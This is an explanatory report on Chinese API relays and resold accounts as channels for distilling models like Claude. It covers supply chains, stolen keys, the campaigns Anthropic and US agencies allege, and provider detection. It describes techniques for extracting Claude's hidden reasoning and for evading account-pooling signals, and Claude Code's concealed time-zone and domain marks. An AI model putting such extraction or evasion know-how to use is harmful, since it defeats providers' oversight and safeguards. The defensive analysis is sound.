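# API relays and resold accounts as channels for model distillation

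## What API relays are and how they can sell so cheaply

An API relay is a server that takes requests for an AI model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini and forwards them through accounts its customers do not hold. (An API, or application programming interface, lets software send requests to a model.) Chinese developers call such a server a "transfer station" (中转站, *zhongzhuan zhan*). Customers pay the relay instead of the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, often at a small fraction of the provider's price. In the first half of 2026, both Anthropic, which provides Claude, and the White House accused Chinese AI developers of using large networks of proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a May 2026 investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that both accusations misread the trade, because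 a much larger retail market lies beneath the handful of AI labs.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends a large set of prompts to the stronger model, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar answers to similar prompts. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before or with its answer, are especially useful because they show how the stronger model reached its result. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), like many others, calls a distillation attack. Distillation requires prompts paired with responses, and both pass through a relay every time a customer uses it.

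### Why customers go through a relay

Relays first of all give customers access to models they cannot easily buy directly. Anthropic bars use of its services from China and some other regions, citing legal, regulatory and security risks in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), and developers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly. A customer in China also needs a foreign phone number, an overseas credit card with a matching billing address, and a VPN to get past China's internet filtering. A relay removes these obstacles, so the customer can pay in RMB through WeChat or Alipay and connect without a VPN.

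People who get their own account may not keep it. Users on Chinese social media frequently report that Anthropic has suspended them without warning despite their precautions, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a June 2026 WIRED article. With a relay, the operator carries that risk and replaces a suspended account with another.

Price also attracts customers, though less uniformly than the Chinese advertising suggests. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays and found that ten charged at least as much as the official API. Their sample included only English-language services that take cards or PayPal, so the even split is weak evidence about the market as a whole, but it does show that some customers will pay full price for convenience. Qian found the same on Taobao, China's largest e-commerce site,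 in 2025. *How to Use Banned US Models in China* reports an official Claude Pro account selling there for 199 RMB, about $27, when Anthropic charged $20.

### The path of one request

Suppose a developer in Shanghai uses a coding tool that normally sends requests to Anthropic. The developer replaces Anthropic's address in the tool's settings with the relay's address and enters a key the relay issued. Nothing else changes, because the relay accepts requests in the format the tool already uses.

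The tool now sends the relay a model name, the conversation so far, some of the developer's code and a list of actions the model may take. Wu and colleagues explain that separate encrypted connections protect this data on its way to the relay and from there to the provider, but the relay itself holds everything as plain text. The relay's software picks an account or key from its account pool, the set of accounts, keys and subscriptions it spreads customers' requests across, and forwards the request under that account's name. Anthropic runs the model, charges the usage to the pooled account and returns the answer. The relay passes the answer back, multiplies the usage by a factor that sets the resale price, and deducts the result from the customer's balance.

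The customer sees the answer, the name of a model, a token count (tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) and a shrinking balance. The relay supplies or passes on all four, so the customer cannot tell from them which model answered. The customer also cannot tell whether the relay kept a copy of the conversation, because storing it leaves no trace in the response.

Anthropic has the full prompt and answer, just as it would with a direct customer, but it can link them only to a pooled account and the internet address of a server outside China. Dozens of strangers may share one account, and a single customer's requests may be spread across many. Only the relay's operator can connect the content to the person or company that requested it.

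Lawful services use the same mechanism. OpenRouter, a Western aggregator that offers many providers' models through one API, also sits between customer and provider, and Qian notes that the two setups look functionally identical. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of relay software, cites an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's monthly language-model tokens in May 2026. Unlike a grey-market relay, a lawful aggregator has agreements with the providers, charges standard rates and discloses where it sends requests.

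*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classes a service as a "shadow API" only if it gives indirect access to proprietary models, serves regions that the provider restricts, uses its own credentials rather than the customer's, and does not document its upstream route. These criteria exclude OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 services that met the criteria, and only one of the 17 held a valid corporate registration in China. Providers know whom to contact with a complaint about an aggregator, but they rarely know this for a relay.

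### The layers of the trade

A relay is one link in a chain of small businesses. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes four layers of this chain, and Qian's account adds secondary resellers.

| Layer | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Card and account merchants (卡商, 号商) | Virtual payment cards that pass US and European billing checks, and accounts registered in bulk. Phone-verification services and people who get accounts through identity checks work alongside them. |
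| Account pools (账号池) | Dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single connection, with automatic switching when a provider flags one. |
| Relays (中转站) | A Chinese-language product with billing, invoices and customer support. |
| Secondary resellers | Wholesale access repackaged for individual buyers on sites such as Taobao. |
| Users | Developers, companies and the makers of apps built on the resold API. |

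Lenhard found that many operators run both a pool and a relay. But almost nobody runs the whole chain, which is how Qian explains the trade's resilience. When a provider closes an account, the pool moves its traffic to another one. When a relay shuts down, the merchants and pools behind it still have stock to sell, and its customers can move to a competitor by changing one address in their settings.

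Starting a replacement relay costs little. Eleven of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified run on open-source gateway software, which many companies use legitimately to share their own accounts among staff. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing. That is a high failure rate, and it is consistent with a market in which trade continues even as individual services close.

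However, this argument assumes that every layer has many interchangeable suppliers. That is easier to see among relays, which advertise, than among the merchants upstream. If a few merchants supply most of the account pools, losing one would disrupt supply far more than losing a relay.

### What a dollar of usage costs

Relays usually quote a price in RMB for each dollar of usage at the provider's official rates. Qian reported a usual price of 1 RMB in May 2026, the same as in the 2025 article. At roughly 7 RMB to the US dollar, that is about 14 cents, a discount of about 86%.

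Lenhard found a much cheaper offer, a package of $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 RMB. That is about 0.13 RMB, or 2 US cents, per dollar of credit, so the buyer gets around $55 of usage for each dollar spent. Lenhard's article gives the figure as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", but the 0.13 is in RMB, not dollars, and the ratio is inverted. The price of 2 cents is consistent with Lenhard's ranking of 49 relays, where the cheapest has a median discount of 97.8%, or just over 2 cents on the dollar, and the tenth cheapest has a discount of 94.1%, or about 6 cents.

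Lenhard's package costs roughly an eighth of Qian's usual rate, but this is weak evidence that prices collapsed between May and late June. Qian was describing an ordinary price, while Lenhard's package came from a price-comparison site where sellers compete on advertised price and the published ranking lists the deepest discounts first. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, also sells fraud prevention, so it gains when AI companies think the problem is large, and parts of the article rely on anonymous posts in a Chinese developer forum. Sellers post their prices in public, so the article's prices are much more reliable than the forum claims about how many millions the operators earn.

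A posted discount also overstates the saving, because it applies to each token the relay counts. Wu and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Where they could check one of these five against its account balance, the relay had charged for the extra tokens. Some of the extra expense may be an unintended result of pooling accounts. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account. A relay that keeps switching accounts loses that saving, so the customer repeatedly pays full price for the same context.

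### Where the cheap supply comes from

Even after those corrections, relays sell access for far less than the provider charges, and who covers the difference depends on where they get it.

Sometimes the provider pays for the discount through free promotional credit. Anthropic has given new API accounts $5 of credit, and merchants register accounts in bulk to collect and resell it. At Qian's rate, one account's credit sells for 5 RMB. At the price of Lenhard's package, it sells for about 0.64 RMB, or 9 US cents, which has to cover the email address, the phone verification and everyone's margin. A single $3,333 package would use up the credit from 667 accounts. Free credits can plausibly supply a relay at Qian's rate, but at Lenhard's price they barely cover the work of registering the accounts.

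Some people and companies pay for more usage than they need and sell the unused quota, which earns them something at any price above zero. Others qualify for educational or corporate discounts, buy at the lower rate, and resell to people who don't qualify. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes larger operations, in which resellers register shell companies abroad, some of them in the United States, and use them to get business contracts from Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division.

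Resellers who split subscriptions take advantage of the difference between the provider's flat and per-token prices. A Claude Max plan costs a flat $200 a month, while the same usage bought by the token through the API can cost far more. Flat pricing works for the provider because most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, but a reseller who divides one plan among dozens of users by the hour uses nearly all of it. The plan costs about 1,400 RMB, so a reseller who charges 1 RMB per dollar of API-equivalent usage breaks even after selling $1,400 of usage, seven times the plan's price. At the price of Lenhard's package, breaking even takes almost $11,000 of usage from the same plan. Whether one plan can yield that much depends on its usage limits, which the provider can tighten.

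Pools also get access through consumer products built on the models, rather than from the AI labs themselves. Lenhard describes abusers passing traffic through poorly guarded customer-support chatbots, so the chatbot's owner pays for the tokens.

Outright theft brings the operator's cost close to zero. Merchants open accounts with stolen cards, or pay with a card and reverse the charge after using the credit. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from theft rather than from the more innocent methods, but expects the two markets to share some people and infrastructure.

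Stolen keys are the best documented form. In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, described break-ins at finance, retail, technology and transport companies. The thieves obtain valid credentials, some from public code repositories, enter a company's cloud account and run models at its expense. In several cases, the victim had never switched on the AI services it was paying for. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. One intruder made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours.

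Google found the same division of labour as in the Chinese trade. Some groups break in, and others run gateways that bundle the stolen keys and resell access. Google's analysts call these gateways "LLM Mixers". *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one such service left a victim with almost $1 million in model costs while its customers paid about $60 a month for unlimited use. An honest reseller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at that price to cover the bill. However, the storefronts in Google's cases are underground and serve criminals, and the published accounts do not tie them to the relays that advertise openly to Chinese developers. The cases show that stolen keys reach resale gateways in volume, but not how much of an ordinary transfer station's stock is stolen.

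A relay could plausibly charge 1 RMB per dollar by using split plans, free credits and discounts. One that charges a small fraction of that probably has stolen supply or makes money in other ways, such as substituting a cheaper model for the one ordered or selling its customers' conversations.

### Who sells and who buys

The most detailed account of the sellers is The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published on October 2, 2026. In one office building in Haidian, a Beijing district with many universities and technology firms, six of about 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude, according to one occupant. The Information put the number of such businesses between thousands and tens of thousands.

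Many sellers come from other businesses that deal in accounts. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column that combines The Information's findings with Qian's, describes merchants who register accounts with email addresses and identity details left over from cryptocurrency or e-commerce ventures. It also describes separate businesses that replace a blocked account within 24 hours. The columnist discloses a business tie to MiniMax, one of the Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses. *AI "Transfer Station" earns a million a month?* (Shouyi and Denise, 2026) traces some relay operators to cryptocurrency "airdrops", which are giveaways of new coins. On Taobao in 2025, Qian found sellers with long experience of topping up game accounts and getting around regional price differences, who treated Claude as another foreign service to resell. One shop that had been open for seven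 years listed Claude under rings and necklaces.

The buyers are even more ordinary. The most popular Claude seller that Qian found on Taobao had more than 50,000 transactions. Many of its reviewers were computing students, some of whom credited Claude with getting them through their courses. Scholars and engineers want Claude because they prefer it to Chinese models for writing code. In *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa reports that big technology firms and startups are among those getting around Anthropic's restrictions. Academics also buy access. Zhang and colleagues traced the 17 services they studied to 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

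Lenhard lists distillation as the third main use, after cheap tokens and getting around regional restrictions, and attributes it to some of the larger commercial buyers. Reviews, informal conversations and forum posts suggest that most customers want a working coding assistant, but none of this is survey evidence, and it doesn't show what share of the tokens goes to the other customers. A few buyers collecting training data could account for a large part of the traffic, and their requests would go through the same pooled accounts as everyone else's.

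## How relay traffic becomes training data, and how strong the evidence is

An AI developer can get training data from a relay in two ways. It can run a distillation campaign, buying access like any other customer and sending prompts written to draw out a particular skill. Or it can buy logs from a relay operator who keeps copies of what ordinary customers send and receive. Campaigns are much better documented than log sales, because providers see every request in a campaign and have published counts, while relay operators copy logs on their own servers, where providers can't see it.

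### Campaigns by AI developers

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most specific public figures. In it, the company accuses three Chinese AI developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive queries |
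| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, agents that operate a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

The simplest use of such exchanges is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its model to reproduce Claude's answers. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, producing reasoning traces to train on. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts, Claude can instead write tens of thousands of tasks or grade the attempts. A developer using Claude as a grader may need only a score from each exchange.

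Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says the developers gained access through commercial proxy services. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the developers' exchanges from those of other customers. Its total of 16 million exchanges is too high if it counted everything the accounts sent, and may be too low if it counted only requests that matched a known pattern. It published one approximate example of a prompt and no underlying data.

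A larger accusation followed in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports on a letter in which Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. A programmer using a coding agent, a tool that calls the model repeatedly while it edits and tests code, can make more than 26 calls in a morning. The counts alone therefore do not show whether the accounts were used for distillation or by Chinese engineers doing their jobs. Anthropic's case depends on what the prompts contained, and outsiders have not seen them.

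### The September advisory and its dates

The US government's most detailed accusation is in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

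The passage on DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its own V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after R1. These include every Claude model on the list, starting with Claude 3.7 in late February 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period, on August 7 and September 29, 2025.

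The list could be accurate if it refers to revised versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek released under the same names. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include a V3 version from March 2025 among the models they compare. US models from the spring of 2025 could have helped train those revisions, and Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to the last V3 releases if the agencies got the end date wrong. But this reading weakens the most newsworthy claim, which concerns the original R1. R1 became famous for its reasoning, and the listed models that DeepSeek could have used before January 2025, essentially GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models.

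The agencies make smaller mistakes of the same kind. They say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out, so the claim can only refer to a later version of M2. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download free from OpenAI and distil without a relay.

The dates are less of a problem for the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already made this accusation on July 22, in a post that PC Watch (2026) reproduced. Freifeld reports that US restrictions of June 12 led Anthropic to disable Fable globally, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 34 days later. Moonshot could still have used data it collected before the shutdown in the last stages of K3's training.

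The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does omit that cost, but DeepSeek's technical report says it covers only the final training run. The omitted access fees may be small. Even at 10 cents an exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost $15,000. The main saving would be in avoiding the work of producing equally good data without Claude, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

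The advisory adds more weight to Anthropic's figures if the agencies had evidence of their own. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities. The advisory may therefore rest largely on the same evidence as Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and argues in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. This doesn't make its counts wrong, and Anthropic holds the logs.

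The accused companies have said very little. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba did not immediately respond in June. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce has responded instead. In a July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), it said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that US companies distil Chinese models too. It also cited the very short interval between the release of American models and their Chinese rivals as evidence against distillation. The short interval is some evidence against a Chinese developer building a whole model from a rival's outputs,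 but much weaker evidence against using those outputs for fine-tuning late in training, especially if Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day.

A lawsuit could force both sides to produce records. But a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that US companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue, because neither US nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case.

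### Harvesting customers' logs

Qian uses the Chinese phrase "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃) to describe the three ways relays profit: from the markup on access, from cheaper models and inflated token counts, and from the logs.

Logs from coding agents would be the most valuable. A single session can contain the customer's request, project files, the model's attempts, the resulting errors and a version the customer accepted. A buyer could keep the sessions that ended in working code and fine-tune a model on them. The tasks would be real, and realistic tasks are harder to invent than exam questions. But the buyer doesn't choose what customers ask, and few customers would ask for the reasoning behind a finished answer, as DeepSeek's prompts did.

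Qian writes that whether operators systematically harvest and sell logs, and to whom, "remains unverified", but later says in the same article that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets". The evidence given supports only the more cautious statement. Several Chinese developers described relays that use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Datasets of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning outputs with no clear origin also circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These datasets show that people collect and share Claude's outputs, but anyone with an ordinary account could have made them.

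Lenhard quotes forum posts about intermediaries who specialise in distillation and a trade worth billions of RMB. All the posts come from one pseudonymous user, who declined to name any company.

Selling logs would cost a relay almost nothing. The lowest relay prices are consistent with log sales, but equally consistent with reselling stolen access. Some operators probably do sell logs, but it is unknown how many do or whether any AI developer trains on them.

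### What outsiders have measured

Two companies have studied relays without access to any provider's records. One of them, the security firm Team Cymru, scanned the internet for relay servers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days and later more than 80,000. They were spread across 457 hosting networks, none of which held more than about 11% of them.

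Over 99% of the first 10,867 servers that Team Cymru's scan found ran one of two related open-source programs. The relays that Lenhard and Zhang and colleagues examined mostly ran a different pair, so the scan probably missed a large part of the trade. The scan also counted servers rather than businesses, and one business may run many servers while a hobbyist may run one for a few friends.

Team Cymru found that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. In eight days, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Separately, seventeen relays that connected directly to Anthropic's API sent it about 81 gigabytes and received about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic writes that this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but that the researchers could not confirm distillation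 because they could not inspect prompts or answers. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, goes further and says some clusters in a sample of 100 servers looked like they were carrying out distillation attacks, but without the prompts, this is a guess based on traffic patterns.

A coding agent could easily produce the same shape. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose a session begins with *C* tokens of instructions and code. On each turn the model writes *r* tokens, and running its commands adds another *t* tokens of results. After *n* turns, the ratio of tokens sent to tokens received is

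*C*/*r* + (1 + *t*/*r*)(*n* − 1)/2.

With *C* = 15,000, *r* = 500 and *t* = 1,000, the ratio reaches 58.5 after 20 turns. That ratio is in tokens. The ratio in bytes is usually lower, because providers usually stream an answer in small pieces and wrap each piece in formatting data. If that triples the size of the download, the session needs about 100 turns to reach the same ratio, which is long but still ordinary. These values are illustrative, and a ratio measured from known coding-agent traffic would be much better evidence, but innocent use can easily produce a ratio of 58 to 1.

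The simplest kind of distillation would push the ratio the other way. The example prompt that Anthropic published is a few dozen words long and asks for detailed reasoning, so the answer would be much longer than the request. A campaign to copy coding skills, such as the one Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, would run agents on tasks and look the same as ordinary coding. A grading campaign would too, because it sends long answers and gets back short scores.

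At roughly four bytes per token, 1.4 gigabytes is at most about 350 million tokens of Claude's output. The seventeen relays' uploads to Anthropic equal only 0.6% of what customers sent to the 304-relay cluster. The rest of the cluster's traffic may have gone to other providers, cloud platforms or further relays, and its ratio of about 2 to 1 does not look like pure coding-agent traffic.

Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, surveyed 100 proxy services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026). It found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose above normal levels in the days after US companies launched new models. Chainalysis suggests that buyers wanted quick access to new capabilities, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm the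 cause from the data.

An AI developer rushing to distil a new model would produce such a rise, but so would thousands of programmers who want to try it. A payment shows that someone bought access, but not what prompts they sent. Payment sizes would be more useful than timing, since a few very large buyers are less likely to be hobbyists. The data would still miss customers who pay by WeChat or Alipay.

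### When the relay sells the wrong model

All of this assumes that a relay delivers the model it advertises. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption between September and December 2025. They identified 17 services and tested three of them, on eight models each, though Qian describes the work as an audit of all 17. They sent each of the 24 endpoints (one model at one service) a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with known models' typical responses, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and another three deviated substantially from the official version.

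In a trial where the researchers knew the true model, the method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would fail by accident. However, four of the eleven failures matched a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would hardly hurt a buyer's training data. Other failures were more damaging. For example, two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model, and one of them charged the official GPT-5 price for it.

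A developer who trained on those answers would be copying a model probably weaker than its own, and the damage would be hard to spot. At one service, the model labelled "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen scored 42.9%. On competition mathematics, they scored 14.4% and 3.3%. A quick check using questions like GPQA's would therefore miss the substitution, and the hard reasoning examples that a distiller wants most would lose the most quality.

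Passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee good data either. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% to about 37%. The researchers suspect the services reduced the model's reasoning allowance to save money.

Model substitution by relays probably hurts log buyers more than developers running their own campaigns. Those developers can send test questions throughout a campaign and drop a relay that fails them. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for evaluating answer quality, which they use to detect providers' countermeasures. Those systems should also catch substitutes. Someone who buys old logs has to rely on the model name the relay recorded, because they can no longer test the model that produced the answers.

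Zhang and colleagues did not test any Claude models, so their failure rate may not apply to the relays that Anthropic's complaints focus on. But if it is at all common for those relays to substitute other models for Claude, some of the "Claude" traffic that researchers observe between customers and relays never reaches Anthropic.

### What relays are mainly for

Security organisations tend to treat relays as attack infrastructure. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes them as services that adversaries may use for large-scale distillation, as well as for hacking and phishing.

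Anthropic describes commercial services that carry other customers' requests alongside the labs', so Qian is unfair to object that it, like the White House, wrongly treats a mass market as the labs' own tool. Neither side settles how much of the traffic comes from each kind of customer.

A rough comparison suggests that ordinary customers account for more relay traffic than distillation does. The alleged Alibaba campaign, the largest that Anthropic has reported, averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If an active user of a coding agent makes 200 calls a day, 3,200 such users would match it. Team Cymru saw more than 4,000 Chinese and Hong Kong addresses on a single cluster of 304 relays, out of tens of thousands of relays. The number of addresses may differ from the number of people, many customers make fewer than 200 calls a day, and Anthropic may have missed other campaigns. Still, it would have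 to have missed several of Alibaba's size for distillation to make up most of a market this large.

For a provider, though, a small share of traffic can cause most of the harm. Thirteen million exchanges aimed at one skill are more useful to a competitor than the same number of students' homework questions, and the homework traffic makes the targeted exchanges harder to detect. Payments from ordinary customers also keep the account pools running between campaigns, so a developer can rent access when it needs it.

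Relays are also only one way to access the models. The NSA, CISA and FBI list them alongside direct API accounts, cloud platforms, third-party aggregators and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign used several access pathways. Anthropic has not said how many of its 16 million exchanges came through relays, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how much training data the developers would lose if every relay closed.

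## Detecting distillation in pooled traffic and tracing it to a developer

To stop distillation through relays, a provider must find out whether an account belongs to a relay, whether that relay carries distillation, and which developer ordered it. Account records and timing can reveal a relay without anyone reading a prompt. Recognising distillation requires comparing prompts across many accounts. Identifying the developer is hardest, because the developer's requests reach the provider through the relay.

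### Is the account part of a relay?

One operator runs all the accounts in a pool, though they may be under hundreds of names, and may pay for dozens of them with the same card. The software that spreads requests over the pool can also make accounts start, pause and change models together, which unrelated customers rarely do. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic saw identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and concluded that one system was probably balancing the load. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which summarizes the September advisory, adds similar registration details and frequent switching between models to these signs.

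NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend comparing an account's usage with its subscription. A reseller profits by using up a flat-price plan, so a resold account tends to run at its limit from the day it opens. The agencies therefore tell providers to look for new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on a scale that normally only a large company needs. A reseller can avoid these signals only by leaving quota unsold, but a developer running a distillation campaign doesn't need to profit from access and can use each account less heavily.

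Each sign has innocent explanations. A company may pay for 40 employees with one card, and a keen programmer can use up a new plan's allowance in a day. Several signs together are much stronger evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The operator ran it through anonymising servers in the United States and logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Within days, the account had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom wanted a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

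Internet addresses alone are less reliable. Okta, which sells sign-up controls, counted over 105,000 automated attempts to register at an AI video company from 251 addresses. That is more than 400 attempts per address, which is easy to spot. More careful operators use residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections with little or no history of abuse, so a provider that blocks those connections risks blocking real households.

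Other companies also hold some of the evidence. Okta found a relay that openly pools Amazon cloud accounts and uses promotional credit to resell Claude. Amazon has the registration and payment records for those accounts, while Anthropic knows what earlier campaigns looked like. The three agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to correlate what they see, though SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established way to do so.

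### The time-zone check in Claude Code

Anthropic also tried to collect evidence from the customer's side of the relay. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the customer's computer and can read settings there that the relay would otherwise hide. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user with exposing this check.

The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, describes how Claude Code's hidden check for Chinese users worked. The program checked whether the computer's clock was set to either Chinese time zone, Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi. It also compared the address receiving its requests with a list of 147 domains, which included Chinese technology companies, AI labs and many Claude relays. It then hid the result in the standing instructions sent with every request. If the time zone was Chinese, it changed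 the hyphens in the date to slashes. If the domain was listed, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with one of three near-identical characters: one for a Chinese domain outside the AI labs, one for a lab, and one for both. The two date formats and four apostrophes, including the ordinary one, allow eight combinations, or three bits of information per request.

A relay that didn't know about the marks would forward them with everything else. Anthropic could then learn that an account with a Singapore address was serving a computer set to Shanghai time.

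Thariq Shihipar, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed the check on X, calling it an experiment launched in March 2026 to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger measures and would remove the code in the July 2 release. Malwarebytes suggested that a US government decision of June 12 to suspend foreigners' access to the models may have prompted the check, but the code had been in Claude Code since at least April 2. Malwarebytes also noted that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the feature, so it is unknown how many relay accounts the check exposed or how many lawful users it marked.

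Some marks were more informative than others. A known relay's domain shows almost conclusively that the request went through that relay. A Chinese time zone shows much less, since a lawful customer may be visiting Shanghai. An AI lab's domain suggests that someone there uses Claude, but a distillation pipeline would leave the same mark as an engineer fixing a bug. All the marks depended on secrecy, because a relay that knows about them can restore the ordinary characters.

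### Does the relay carry distillation?

The sample prompt that Anthropic published in February asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, produce findings based on real data, and show its full reasoning. A bank, a hospital or a student could send that. Asking for the reasoning is also normal, because people want to check an analysis before relying on it. The prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations that target the same narrow skill.

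A detector therefore has to look at groups of accounts. Ordinary relay customers send a mixture of homework, web development and business documents, so a large group whose requests focus on one capability stands out. Repeated templates are another sign, because a program that fills in blanks repeats the same sentences in the same order. A provider can ignore the parts that change and count how often the rest recurs. But lawful apps also attach identical instructions to every customer's request, so repetition alone is weak evidence of distillation.

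Attempts to obtain reasoning traces are a more specific sign of distillation, because Claude normally shows a summary of its reasoning and few customers need the original. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Another lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different extraction technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Providers can look for such bursts of failed attempts to detect an operation before its main campaign starts.

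DeepSeek and Moonshot saved the coded references that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, then used them in new sessions to recover that reasoning. A reference appearing in a session other than the one that produced it is a strong sign of extraction, although a relay that switches accounts during an ordinary conversation might cause something similar.

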